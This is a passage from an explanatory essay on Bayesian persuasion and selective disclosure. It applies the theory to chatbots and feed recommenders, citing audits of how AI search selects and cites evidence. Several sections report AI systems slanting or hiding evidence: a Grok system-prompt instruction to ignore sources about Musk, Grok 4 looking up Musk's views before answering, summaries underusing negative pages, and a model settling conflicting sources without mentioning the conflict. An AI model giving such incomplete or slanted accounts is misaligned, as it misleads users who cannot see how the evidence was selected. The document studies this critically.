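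The user's beliefs are still correct on average, because she has the right odds for the size of the pool. A user who assumed every record was complete would believe that the useless product works.

### Private follow-up experiments

The sender may also be able to produce more evidence. In Dai and colleagues' model, he can commit to one public experiment, then run more in private and disclose only the results he likes. They have in mind drug companies, which must register some trials in advance but can run others later. They note that only 40.9% of the 4,209 trials that had to report results to the US Food and Drug Administration in 2018 and 2019 did so within the one-year limit.

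If the receiver knows how many extra experiments the sender can run, he can prove that he is hiding nothing by running worthless experiments until he has used up his capacity and disclosing them all. If she does not know his capacity, he may be unable to prove this, and he can lose some of the payoff that full commitment would give him.

Whether the sender loses depends on whether he would be tempted to look further. In Dai and colleagues' example, the receiver takes action 0 if she gives the good state a probability below 1/3, action 3 if it is above 2/3, and action 2 in between. The sender wants the highest action he can get. If the public experiment leaves her probability at 1/2, he can privately find out the state and disclose it only if it is good, which raises her action from 2 to 3 at no risk, so she has reason to wonder why he hasn't. At 3/4 she already takes his favorite action,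 so he has nothing to gain from another look. The prosecutor has nothing to gain either. His investigation leaves the judge either certain that the defendant is innocent, in which case no further evidence can help the prosecutor, or with a 0.5 probability of guilt, at which she already convicts.

Arieli and Stewart show how a stricter experiment can make up for selective disclosure when the sender does all his research in private. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the receiver adopts it if she is at least 75% sure that it is good. With full commitment, the sender would use a test that passes every good product and a third of the bad ones. In the private case, the number of tests he can run is random: one with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, and so on. He uses a test that passes every good product but only 20% of the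 bad ones, repeats it as often as he can, and discloses a pass if he gets one. If the receiver took a pass at face value, she would be 83% sure that the product is good. But a bad product gets at least one pass a third of the time, so the correct posterior is 75%, which is just enough for her to adopt. She is not misled, and he sells exactly as often as he would with full commitment.

A receiver who took the evidence at face value in such an equilibrium could draw a badly wrong conclusion. Arieli and Stewart describe another equilibrium, in which the sender privately learns the state and then chooses which of two further results to disclose. Taken at face value, one result lowers the probability of a state from 50% to 42%. But the sender discloses it mostly when that state is the true one, so the receiver correctly raises her probability to 67%.

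The two papers reach different conclusions about the sender partly because they differ on what the receiver may believe after a disclosure she did not expect. In Arieli and Stewart's main result, she may respond to unexpected proof that a product is good by treating the product as bad, which deters the sender from producing such proof. When they require her to accept what the evidence proves, and the sender cares only about her action, their condition for guaranteeing his full payoff matches Dai and colleagues'.

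The result also no longer holds if there is even a small chance that the prosecutor could not run any test. A committed prosecutor never lets a guilty defendant go free, but now some guilty defendants come to court with no evidence against them. The judge must either acquit them or convict whenever the prosecutor is silent, and if she convicts, he would hide every result that points to innocence. By Arieli and Stewart's condition, he can no longer get his full 60% of convictions.

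### Who gains when the rule is public

All these models describe equilibria, so the receiver works out the sender's strategy correctly. Li and Zhu found that, under that assumption, a sender never loses by announcing his rule. In games of pure conflict he does not gain either, because the receiver would ignore his messages whether or not he announced it.

This comparison covers only the sender's side. The prosecutor needs a public and binding rule to win any convictions, but the judge is right equally often with or without one, so only the prosecutor benefits from making the rule public.

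In one of the games that Li and Zhu study, both parties gain when the sender's rule is public. The state is a number between 0 and 1. The receiver wants her action to match it, and the sender wants her action to be higher by a fixed amount b. Each one's loss grows with the square of the distance between her action and the one they want. If the rule is public, he cannot push her estimates up on average, and any vagueness hurts him as much as it hurts her, so his best rule is to reveal everything. If the rule is private, he is tempted to exaggerate and she discounts what he tells her, and once b reaches a quarter he cannot tell her anything useful. Whether a receiver should want the rule made public therefore depends on which rule the sender would then choose.

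### Learning from a track record

A receiver who cannot reason about the sender's interests may still learn his rule from experience. In *Frequentist Persuasion* (Sood and Best, 2025), the sender commits to a rule in private, and the receiver sees K past cases, each with the message he sent and the true state. She estimates probabilities by counting these cases. If 12 of the 20 defendants in past cases with message g were guilty, she estimates a 60% probability of guilt after g. If a message appears in none of the past cases, she acts as she would without information.

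As K grows, the sender's best rule and his payoff approach those of ordinary Bayesian persuasion. In the courtroom example, the judge gains nothing from Bayesian persuasion, and Sood and Best show that she does best with some finite number of past cases.

The reason is that the prosecutor's optimal rule leaves no margin for error, since it puts the probability of guilt after g at exactly 0.5. A judge who estimates it from a long but finite record lands slightly below 0.5 about half the time, and then acquits everybody. To avoid this, the prosecutor lets fewer innocent defendants yield g, so that her estimate is likely to clear the threshold. Working through the model with the numbers of the original example gives approximately these results:

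| Past cases the judge has seen | Innocent defendants who yield g | Conviction rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 51% | 50% |
| 20 | 24% | 40% | 82% |
| 100 | 28% | 47% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 54% | 75% |
| Knows the rule | 43% | 60% | 70% |

With 20 cases, the judge is right more often than a judge who knows the rule exactly. For any fixed rule, she would prefer more data. She gains from having less data only because the prosecutor anticipates her mistakes and compensates for them.

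The first row shows that a judge with a very short record can do worse than if she had ignored the prosecutor. With two past cases, the prosecutor can report g for everyone. The judge then convicts if at least one of the two past defendants was guilty. This happens 51% of the time however strict the prosecutor's test is, so he would gain nothing from a stricter one. She is right half the time, compared with 70% if she had ignored him.

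A sender who wants to be understood also has to consider how easily people can learn his rule. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* gives an upper limit on what he loses when the receiver has to learn the rule. The limit shrinks as she sees more cases, and grows with the number of messages and with how close they bring her to indifference between two actions. In the paper's example of a planner who sends safety alerts, the rules that work best for people still learning them use fewer messages and make the right response to each one clearer. Sood and Best similarly argue that a sender whose interests match the receiver's may use one message for several similar states. She soon learns a message that covers several states, but she may never have seen one that he reserves for a single rare state.

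Sometimes a receiver can learn a good deal about the selection rule without learning the truth about past cases. Three studies chosen at random are all favorable for about 29% of products, while the best three of ten are all favorable for 92%. If the assistant shows three favorable studies for each of three unrelated products, a user who first thought the two rules equally likely should now think the selective one 32 times as likely as the random one. But she has to have the right rules in mind. The car dealer who failed his good cars and passed bad ones kept the pass rate at exactly 60%, so a buyer could have caught him only by learning the quality of the cars.

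Sood and Best's results still hold if the receiver sees only noisy evidence of the true states, provided that the evidence distinguishes between those states well enough. The results also assume that the past cases are a random sample and that they were produced by the same rule she now faces. An AI system that its operator updates, or that tailors its selection to each user, may violate both assumptions.

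### Doubting an honest sender

Experience can also lead a receiver to distrust a sender who keeps his word. In *Persuasion in the Long Run* (Ko, 2025), a seller announces his rule and always follows it, but the buyers are not sure that his messages carry any information. They compare the announced rule with an alternative under which each message appears just as often but is uninformative, and they switch to whichever explains the record sufficiently better.

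Suppose the car dealer keeps his promise to pass all the good cars (30% of the total) and 3/7 of the bad ones, but buyers also consider an alternative rule that passes 60% of cars regardless of quality. The probability that a car passes and turns out good is 0.3 under the announced rule and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 under the alternative. The probability that it passes and turns out bad is 0.3 under the announced rule and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 under the alternative. Each bad car sold therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the alternative by 1.4, and each good one multiplies them by 0.6. If buyers switch to the alternative once the record is at least five times as likely under it as under the announced rule, five bad cars in a row are enough. Half of the cars that pass are bad, so the first five cars sold are all bad about 3% of the time.

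After the switch, nobody buys. Buyers learn a car's quality only by buying it, so they never see the evidence that would restore their trust. A patient dealer may therefore do better by passing only the good cars. He sells half as many, but no passed car turns out bad, so buyers never switch. Ko finds that the danger disappears if every action reveals the state, because buyers then settle on the true rule in the long run.

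### The limits of caution

A receiver with neither a track record nor a good idea of the sender's interests can still act cautiously. Economists call someone who dislikes not knowing the probabilities *ambiguity averse*. In the most extreme version, she judges each action by its worst expected result under any rule she considers possible. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (2024) uses a milder version, in which she acts as if she gave the less favorable rules more weight than she really does. If the user who gave even odds to a random sample and a selective one were cautious in this way, she would decide whether to buy as if the selective one were more likely.

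This caution protects her from buying useless products, but a sender who wants her to choose the safe option can exploit it. *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency* (Cheng, 2021) gives an example that builds on a theory by Beauchêne, Li and Li. A new policy is as likely to succeed as to fail. A voter prefers it to the status quo unless she is at least two-thirds sure that it will fail, and a politician wants to keep the status quo. With an ordinary signal structure, he can get her to choose the status quo three-quarters of the time.

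He can do better by running a study that settles the question and reporting the answer in a code, without telling the voter which of the two messages means "fail". After either message, she thinks that the policy may be certain to fail, judges it by that possibility, and chooses the status quo. Yet before the message arrived, she would have preferred always choosing the new policy to always choosing the status quo, whatever the code, so by her own earlier judgment the perfectly informative study has left her worse off than no study at all.

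Cheng shows that the politician's extra gain disappears if the receiver commits to a plan in advance and both judge actions by the worst case. If he is less cautious than she is, he can still gain in some games. This is a reason for a user faced with unexplained selections to decide beforehand what would change her mind, rather than reconsider the worst case after each answer.

### When a binding rule tells her less

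The methods so far try to make up for a rule that the receiver cannot see. Unraveling gives a reason to doubt that she would always be better off if the sender published his rule and bound himself to it. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) tested this reason in an experiment, *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, which appeared in its final form in 2022.

An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones, and a computer draws one. The receiver guesses its color and earns $2 if she is right. The sender earns $2 if she guesses red. He first chooses a communication plan, which she sees. He then learns the color and can secretly revise the plan. His message comes from the original plan with probability 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the treatment, and otherwise from the revision. This probability is his degree of commitment. In half the treatments he can lie, and in the others he can only report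 the true color or stay silent.

Suppose the sender cannot lie. Without commitment, he always reports a red ball, so silence means blue and the receiver learns everything. With full commitment, he does better by promising to stay silent about every red ball and half of the blue ones. When he is silent, the ball is then red with probability 1/2, and she guesses red. She now guesses red in two-thirds of the rounds instead of one-third, and she is right only two-thirds of the time instead of always, which is no better than guessing blue every time. His commitment stops the unraveling that would otherwise reveal the color of every ball, but only because he shows her the plan.

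If the sender can lie, commitment instead makes his messages carry some information, when they would otherwise carry none. Under full commitment, the theory predicts the same amount of information whether or not he can lie.

The experiment had 384 students from New York University in 24 sessions. Each kept the same role for 25 paid rounds, with a new random partner each time, and the analysis used the last ten rounds. Fréchette and colleagues measured information as the correlation between the ball's color and the guess of an ideal Bayesian receiver, where 1 means that the sender's messages always let her guess correctly:

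| Degree of commitment | Cannot lie: predicted | Cannot lie: observed | Can lie: predicted | Can lie: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Both effects appeared in the predicted direction. When senders could not lie, more commitment reduced the information they passed on, but only by about a quarter as much as predicted. Individual senders also changed their behavior between the two stages as the theory predicts. With 80% commitment and no lying, they hid good news while bound by a plan and disclosed it once they were free, and average informativeness rose from 0.83 in their announced plans to 0.99 in their revisions.

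Receivers paid attention to how binding the plan was. When the announced plan implied that a message meant red with a probability above one half, they were more likely to guess red under full commitment than under 20% commitment, by 40 percentage points if the sender could lie and 56 if he could not. But they still made mistakes, and using their real guesses instead of the ideal ones lowered the correlations under full commitment to 0.22 if the sender could lie and 0.68 if he could not.

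Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap between theory and behavior to "commitment blindness". Some senders planned as if they had no commitment power, so when they could not lie, they reported the red balls. Their messages were therefore more informative than a receiver could expect from a sender who had learned to exploit his commitment.

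## How language models and recommenders select evidence, and what users see of it

In the urn experiment, the receiver could see the sender's whole plan on one screen. When a chatbot uses the web to answer a question, several programs select the evidence in turn, and parts of the resulting selection rule may not be written down anywhere. A *curation policy* is the selection rule that an AI system in effect follows, whether or not anyone has written it down.

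### From the question to the answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot with web search whether a product works. Evidence can be lost at every step that leads to the answer, beginning with the model's training. A language model learns from a huge body of text, and further training shapes how it responds. If it answers from what it learned in training, she sees no sources, and nobody can list the evidence behind the answer.

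It therefore matters whether the model searches at all. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, sent 380 requests to each of three models with a search tool available. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini searched for 50.3% of requests and Google's gemini-3.5-flash for 88.2%, while Perplexity's Sonar always searches. Whether a model searches may also depend on the kind of question. In *From Prompt to Recommendation*, Tannenbaum (2026) found that ChatGPT ran a visible search for 18 of 23 commercial questions but only 2 of 55 informational ones. The sample is small, and Tannenbaum works for an AI visibility vendor.

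The company that runs a chatbot gives it standing instructions, called a system prompt. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI cofounder blamed an employee for adding it without asking anyone, and that the company quickly removed it. While the instruction was in place, Grok said it lacked the data to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X with certainty, but called Musk "a notable contender". Euronews (2025) found that Grok named Musk after the instruction was removed. Users could discover this selection rule because xAI lets them read Grok's system prompts.

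Next, the model turns the question into search queries. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, observed this step in four versions of ChatGPT by reading the data its server streams to the browser. The oldest version searched for the user's exact words in 5.5% of runs, and the other three never did. When the question was in Chinese, two versions searched only in English about two-thirds of the time, so pages in Chinese had little chance of being found. Someone who reads only the answer would not notice that the search was in English.

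A search engine then returns a ranked list of pages. Depending on the version, Jiang and colleagues counted an average of 19 to 74 main candidate pages per answer, and 6 to 8 that ChatGPT selected as references. Even the data stream does not record the pages that the search engine passed over. The candidates also change from run to run. In the two versions with the most data, more than 40% of the candidate pages for a question appeared in only one of twenty identical runs.

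AI answers leave out some pages for reasons unrelated to their content. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's chatbot Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including Reuters, the BBC and Nature, across thousands of queries. All 21 use a setting that lets websites opt out of Gemini. A user who took the absence of Reuters articles as bad news, as in the unraveling argument, would be mistaken, because Reuters has opted out regardless of what its reporting shows.

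The model may not read the pages it finds, either. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked models about facts that had changed since their training. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, using its own web search, answered 53.6% of the time from the short extracts in the search results, without opening a page. In August 2026, for example, it found 18 results, opened none, and confirmed that Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal, although his successor had taken over in March. Luna still got 93.5% of open questions right, so answering from extracts usually works. But when Walters and colleagues gave seven model configurations identical search results, answers based only on extracts were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened.

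### What the summary leaves out

When the model writes an answer, it does not draw equally on the sources it has chosen. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, put 11,000 real search queries to several systems. For a sample of the answers, they split each summary into single factual statements and used a language model to estimate how well each cited page supported them. In AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, the statements drew on social media and forum pages 22 percentage points less than on the average cited source, and on pages with a negative tone 14 points less. Because both kinds of page still appear in the list of sources, the summary looks more broadly based than it is.

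A bias against negative pages matters to someone who wants to know whether a product works, because unfavorable studies may be left out. But the measure does not show that the neglected pages deserved more space, since they may have been irrelevant or repetitive. Huang and colleagues also found that long pages counted for more than short ones, but most of that pattern disappeared when they averaged over all the passages in a page instead of taking the best match.

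The answers contained few tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps". These made up 2.5% of the text when GPT-4o-mini answered without searching, 1.5% when it searched, and 1.0% in AI Overviews. The figures do not measure how much doubt the sources expressed, but they do mean that users who take hedging as a sign of weak evidence have fewer cues to judge by.

Sources can also contradict each other, and the model may choose between them without mentioning the conflict. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, gave a small model, Qwen 0.8B, questions with two documents that supported incompatible answers. They instructed it to describe any disagreement before answering. Across 1,500 cases, it mentioned the conflict in 35.3% and left the question open in only 22.4%. Asked when the first Pokémon game came out, with one document giving 1996 and the other 1989, it answered 1989 without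 mentioning the disagreement. Assefa and Cho tested only this model and another small one, so larger models may well do better. Users of a commercial chatbot would not normally have both documents in front of them, and an answer that hides a conflict looks the same as one where the sources agree.

### What the citations show

Citations are the part of the process that users are meant to see. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the pages in the models' search logs with the pages cited in 13,929 answers from March and April 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten relevant pages and cited five. Gemini gave no clickable citation in 92% of its answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o models seemed to cite nearly every page they visited, but 7% of their citations were missing from their logs. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trims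 the logs to little more than the pages the answer cites. If so, researchers cannot use the logs to work out which pages the model visited but did not cite.

These citation patterns do not last. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), which covers 396,188 citations, reports that Gemini cites about ten pages per answer and Perplexity cites nothing in 96% of its answers, nearly the reverse of the earlier pattern. The two studies used different questions and probably different settings, but a user who had learned in 2025 which system shows its sources would have been badly out of date.

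A citation is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) checked 98,020 claims from AI Overviews against the cited pages. The pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%. Mistakes and bad citations tend to go together. In one of Walters and colleagues' tests, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to pages that contradicted the answer. Grossman and colleagues describe an AI Overview that named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match that had not yet taken place. Of the several sources it cited, only a post from a satirical account claimed that he had won.

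A careful user could find such errors by clicking through to the sources, but few do. AI Overviews show three sources unless the user asks for more, and Huang and colleagues cite a Pew Research study in which people clicked on a source inside the summary in 1% of visits.

### The same steps in a feed

A feed recommender, which fills the home page of a social network or video site, works in a similar way. It first narrows millions of items to perhaps a few hundred candidates, such as posts from accounts the user follows and posts that similar people liked. A trained model then predicts how likely the user is to click on, like, reply to or keep watching each candidate. The system combines these predictions into a score for each candidate and sorts the candidates by score.

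Suppose the score is the chance of a like plus ten times the chance of a reply. A calm post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.30. An infuriating post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.45, so it ranks higher. The engineers who set the weights may have wanted only to encourage conversation. The user sees the infuriating post at the top, but not the posts the recommender left out, the predictions or the weights. She also has less reason than the chatbot's user to think about how the posts were selected, because she hasn't asked a question. She may just get the impression that many people are angry.

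### Different systems, different evidence

If all search systems drew on much the same pages, it would matter less that users cannot see the selection. They do not. Grossman and colleagues sent 11,500 queries to Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini, all of which belong to Google. They measured overlap as the number of sources two lists share, divided by the number of different sources in the two lists combined, so 1 means identical lists. They then repeated 100 of the queries to see how much each system agrees with itself:

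| Lists of sources compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| AI Overviews and ordinary results | 0.18 |
| Gemini and ordinary results | 0.16 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 |
| Ordinary results, two runs | 0.78 |
| AI Overviews, two runs | 0.66 |
| Gemini, two runs | 0.46 |

Low overlap also occurs between ordinary search engines, and it does not prove that any of the selections is bad. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, ordinary Google results were even less similar to Bing's than to either AI system's. AI systems differ from search engines in that they turn the list into an answer before the user can pick from it.

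Other audits also find large gaps. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 popular queries and found that 29.8% of the websites cited in AI Overviews were absent from the first page of ordinary results. For health questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that AI Overviews cited 44.4% of the top five ordinary results. The two studies differ on the quality of the cited sites. Xu and colleagues rate the websites in AI Overviews as more credible than those in the ordinary results, while *Does the Citation Matter?* finds that AI Overviews cite fewer government and academic health sites and more commercial publishers. The studies used different queries and measures of quality, so both may be right.

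For a user who wants to know whether a product works, the most important difference between systems may be whose pages they cite. According to *What Drives AI Citations?*, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to the brands' own websites, compared with 17% of Gemini's. Some cited pages may also have no human author. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) ran a detector on the pages that four systems cited for 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and it classed about 16% of the pages as AI-generated.

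AI search engines can give similar answers from different sources. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) put the same 500 questions to Google in English and Chinese and to the Chinese search engine Baidu. The answers were fairly similar in meaning across these settings, but the sets of websites behind them had an overlap of only 0.008 to 0.034. This similarity may not be independent confirmation, since models can learn the same text in training. Li and colleagues also did not check whether the answers were correct.

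At the other extreme, each system can answer consistently yet contradict the others. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 50 times each from two countries. Asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put the buffalo race Kambala first every time. Perplexity never mentioned it and gave the same three other sports every time. A user of any one system would see a stable answer and have no reason to suspect that selection had shaped it.

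### Does the model of persuasion fit?

All these steps can be written as part of a signal structure. The state of the world determines which evidence exists, and the curation policy turns that evidence into a message:

Pr(message | state) = Σ Pr(pool | state) × Pr(message | pool)

The sum runs over all possible evidence pools. For a chatbot that searches, the second factor is itself a chain. If each step depends only on the question and the steps just before it, then

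Pr(message | pool) = Σ Pr(queries) × Pr(candidates | queries, pool) × Pr(sources | candidates) × Pr(answer | sources)

where the sum runs over every set of queries, candidates and sources that could lead to the message. The user sees the answer and some of the sources. To update correctly, she would need all four probabilities, as well as the chance that the model skips the search and answers from memory.

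In principle, a receiver can still learn from evidence selected partly at random if they know the probabilities, as the judge did with the prosecutor's partly random test. But a chatbot's user sees only one answer, drawn from a distribution they don't know. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that two answers from the same system to the same question put different items first 32% of the time.

An AI system's rule for selecting evidence binds only until the next update, which nobody has to announce. This makes the assumption that the sender is bound to his rule harder to defend for AI systems than it looked. Two of the four ChatGPT versions that Jiang and colleagues were studying disappeared before they could finish. Twice, after 14 and 16 successful runs, ChatGPT switched them to a different model without telling them. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,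 2025) reported that xAI changed Grok's instructions again in July 2025, this time to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. A user who had worked out Grok's policy in June would have had to work it out again.

The policy also depends on details that users have no reason to think about. Grossman and colleagues edited queries by changing "what is" to "what's", abbreviating a word, or adding or removing a question mark. On their measure of agreement between ranked lists, where 1 means identical, AI Overviews scored 0.69 for two identical queries from the same device and place, but only 0.49 after one of these edits. Moving from a phone to a desktop computer had almost as large an effect. Two people who compare their experiences with the same chatbot may therefore be describing different policies.

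Users seldom find out the truth about past cases, so they have little track record to learn from. Someone who asks which of two diets is healthier, or what a politician is known for, will probably never get an independent answer to compare with the chatbot's. Walters and colleagues could count errors only because they had compiled 225 known facts from official records and other public sources.

The most awkward departure from the model is that the sender may not know the selection rule either. The prosecutor designed his investigation, whereas a developer designs the training process and then has to measure which sources the resulting system favors. This is laborious. When two items compete closely for first place in an answer, Busch-Geertsema and colleagues find that eight runs are enough to identify the more frequent one only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60% of the time. A developer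 or regulator also has to test the version that people use, because another version may select sources differently. In *Sources of Truth*, gpt-5.4-mini cited 31 websites in the entire audit when researchers reached it through the API, while the ChatGPT product cited 641 for the English questions alone.

### Secret, unreadable and unknown policies

Users may be unable to see a curation policy for three quite different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

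A policy is *secret* if the operator knows it but does not publish it. Google acknowledges that it withholds AI Overviews for some sensitive topics, but Xu and colleagues note that it does not publish the criteria. They found overviews for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others, with lower rates for politically sensitive topics. Yet Grossman and colleagues got overviews for 93.8% of their questions about what particular American politicians are known for. Unless Google publishes its criteria, outsiders can only guess at a rule that fits both results.

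Anyone can inspect an *unreadable* policy, but inspecting it does not give them the probabilities. Qwen's developers publish its weights, the 800 million numbers that determine which of two conflicting documents it will follow, but nobody can tell which one by reading them. Assefa and Cho had to record the model's internal activity over many examples to find a pattern that predicted, almost without error, which document an answer would come from. Whether the model would mention the conflict depended on a different pattern, at a later stage of processing.

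An *unknown* policy is one that nobody has worked out, including the developer. Grok 4 seems to have had one in July 2025. The Decoder reports that it searched for Musk's own opinions before answering questions about Israel and Palestine, abortion or immigration, although its system prompt contained no such instruction. It did not do so when asked about the best type of mango. The AI researcher Simon Willison told the Associated Press that users could "watch it literally do a search on X" for Musk's views (reproduced in Willison 2025). In this case users could see the selection taking place, but xAI had no written rule to publish. xAI later said that Grok had stopped searching for Musk's views.

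One system can have policies of all three kinds, and a policy can change from one kind to another. If a developer measures an unknown policy and keeps the results to itself, the policy becomes secret. A promise to publish all written rules would not cover policies that nobody has written down.

### A sender without an aim

One could object that none of this is persuasion, and that the theory does not apply, because a sender must have a persuasive aim. The prosecutor wants convictions, but a language model that underuses forum posts may have no aim, and its developer may not have intended this.

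The objection holds for part of the theory. Kamenica and Gentzkow's results about which signal structure the sender will choose depend on what he wants. An accidental policy need not leave the receiver exactly at her threshold, and may even serve her well. But Bayes' rule uses the probabilities in a signal structure regardless of what produced them. If the jailer avoids saying "c" because he finds the name hard to pronounce, hearing "b" changes the prisoner's chances exactly as much as if he avoided it to hide something.

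Suppose the pool again contains ten studies, and a ranking system built only to predict clicks has learned that people prefer good news. If it always picks the three studies most likely to attract clicks, it shows three favorable ones whenever the pool has them. The persuasive assistant follows the same rule, so the correct posterior is again 55%. Suppose instead that, for each of the three places, any favorable study still in the pool is only three times as likely to be picked as any unfavorable one. The probability of seeing three favorable studies is then 0.75 if the product works and 0.23 if it does not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.3 and a posterior of 77%. A user who assumes the studies are a random sample arrives at 89% in both cases. Her error depends on how strongly the system favors good news, whether or not it was built to persuade her.

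The receiver's task can even be harder when the sender has no aim. To correct for the prosecutor's bias or read a seller's silence as bad news, the receiver has to know what the sender wants. Neither method works on a selection policy that nobody intended, because it may favor the product on one question and count against it on the next.

A system that isn't designed to persuade can still pass on other people's persuasion. Companies now adapt their web pages so that AI systems will pick them, a practice known as generative engine optimization. Tannenbaum found that GPT models mentioned a brand in 2.8% of answers when neither the brand nor its website appeared in the visible search. The figure was 49% when the answer cited the brand's own website, though the model had not searched for the brand by name. Part of this gap must reflect questions for which the brand was a good answer anyway, and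 the data come from a company with an interest in the subject. But if citing the website causes even some of the gap, sellers have good reason to write for the selection rule.

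## What people infer when they do not know the selection rule

Economists use the term *selection neglect* for treating selected evidence as a random sample, as the user did with the three favorable studies. The most direct test of whether real people do this is to vary what they know about the selection rule while keeping the evidence and the task the same.

### One urn, three sets of instructions

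López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, ran this test with students in Valencia. Each student had a virtual urn of 100 red and blue balls, and knew that 10, 40 or 60 of them were red, each equally likely. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls, returning each one to the urn before the next draw. It showed the student every red ball, but each blue one only with probability 10%. The student then guessed how many red balls the urn held and said how confident she was. The experimenters later picked one round at random and paid her 10 euros if her guess in that round was right.

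Students in the Transparent group knew all of this. Those in the Fuzzy group knew that the computer drew five balls per round and would show them only some, but not how it chose which ones. Those in the Opaque group knew only that they would see between zero and five balls per round. Each group had 62 students.

Over the ten rounds, the computer drew 50 balls. If the urn held 40 red balls, about 20 of the draws were red and 30 were blue. The student saw all 20 red balls but only about 3 of the blue ones, so 20 ÷ 23, or 87%, of the balls she saw were red. The average results for the three urns are:

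| Red balls in the urn | Red balls drawn and shown | Blue balls drawn | Blue balls shown | Red share of the balls shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 45 | 4.5 | 53% |
| 40 | 20 | 30 | 3 | 87% |
| 60 | 30 | 20 | 2 | 94% |

More than half of the balls shown are red even when the urn holds only 10 red ones. A student who assumes the balls shown are a random sample will therefore tend to guess 60, whichever urn she has.

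A student who knows the rule can ignore the blue balls and divide the number of red ones by 50. If she sees 20 red balls and 3 blue ones, she knows that the other 27 draws were blue too. An urn with 40 red balls is then (0.6 ÷ 0.4)^(30 − 20), or about 58, times as likely to produce the 50 draws as one with 60. If she took the 23 visible balls at face value, she would calculate that the urn with 60 is (0.6 ÷ 0.4)^(20 − 3), or about 985, times as likely to produce them as the one with 40.

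The results were:

| | Transparent | Fuzzy | Opaque | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses of 60 red balls | 31.3% | 53.1% | 56.6% | 33.3% |
| Average guess | 38.2 | 46.0 | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| Students who won the prize | 54.8% | 46.8% | 38.7% | – |

On average, students who knew the rule (the Transparent group) corrected for it. Students who knew only that some balls were missing did hardly better than students who knew nothing, and the difference between these two groups' guesses was not statistically significant. Each treatment ran in a single session, so some of the differences may come from which students attended, but the gap between the Transparent group and the other two is large.

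More evidence made the errors worse in the Fuzzy and Opaque groups. Between the first round and the last, the average guess rose from 40.6 to 51.0 in the Fuzzy group and from 45.6 to 49.8 in the Opaque group, while it fell from 42.1 to 36.6 in the Transparent group. About 60% of the guesses in the Fuzzy and Opaque groups were exactly what a student would give if she treated the visible balls as a random sample. Training in statistics made no difference. In the Fuzzy group, students who did better on a test of careful thinking were more likely to treat the balls as a random sample.

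The students' confidence is perhaps more worrying than their guesses, because it did not differ significantly between the groups and on average rose over the ten rounds in all of them. Students in the Fuzzy and Opaque groups could have noticed that something was wrong. They knew that no urn held more than 60 red balls, and a random sample of 23 from even that urn would contain at least 20 red balls only about once in 200 tries. The experimenters did not pay for accurate confidence ratings, so students may have given them little thought.

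López-Pérez and colleagues also show how a careful reasoner could wrongly conclude that nothing was missing. Suppose her urn holds 10 red balls, but she believes it holds 60 and wonders whether the computer is hiding blue ones. She will see no balls in about 35% of rounds. If the urn really held 60 red balls and the computer hid the blue ones, the screen would be empty less than 1% of the time, so each empty screen seems to be evidence that the computer is not hiding any. But students whose urns did hold 60 red balls should have discovered the selection by this reasoning, and they behaved no differently from the rest, so it explains at most part of the error.

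### Knowing the rule and ignoring it anyway

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) found that many people do not correct for selection even when they know the rule, although the Transparent group's results might suggest that knowing the rule is enough.

His participants, at the University of Bonn, estimated the average of six numbers, which a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They first saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. If they guessed "above", the computer showed them all the remaining numbers above 100, and added lower ones only if it would otherwise have shown fewer than three. If they guessed "below", it did the reverse. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start. So they could work out that after a guess of "above", any missing number was below 100, and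 70 on average.

In one task, the screen showed 150, 110, 150 and 110, and two numbers were missing. The correct estimate counts each missing number as 70, which gives (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 = 110. The average of the four visible numbers is 130, and the median answer was 120. A control group also saw a 70 in place of each missing number, and its median answer was 110.

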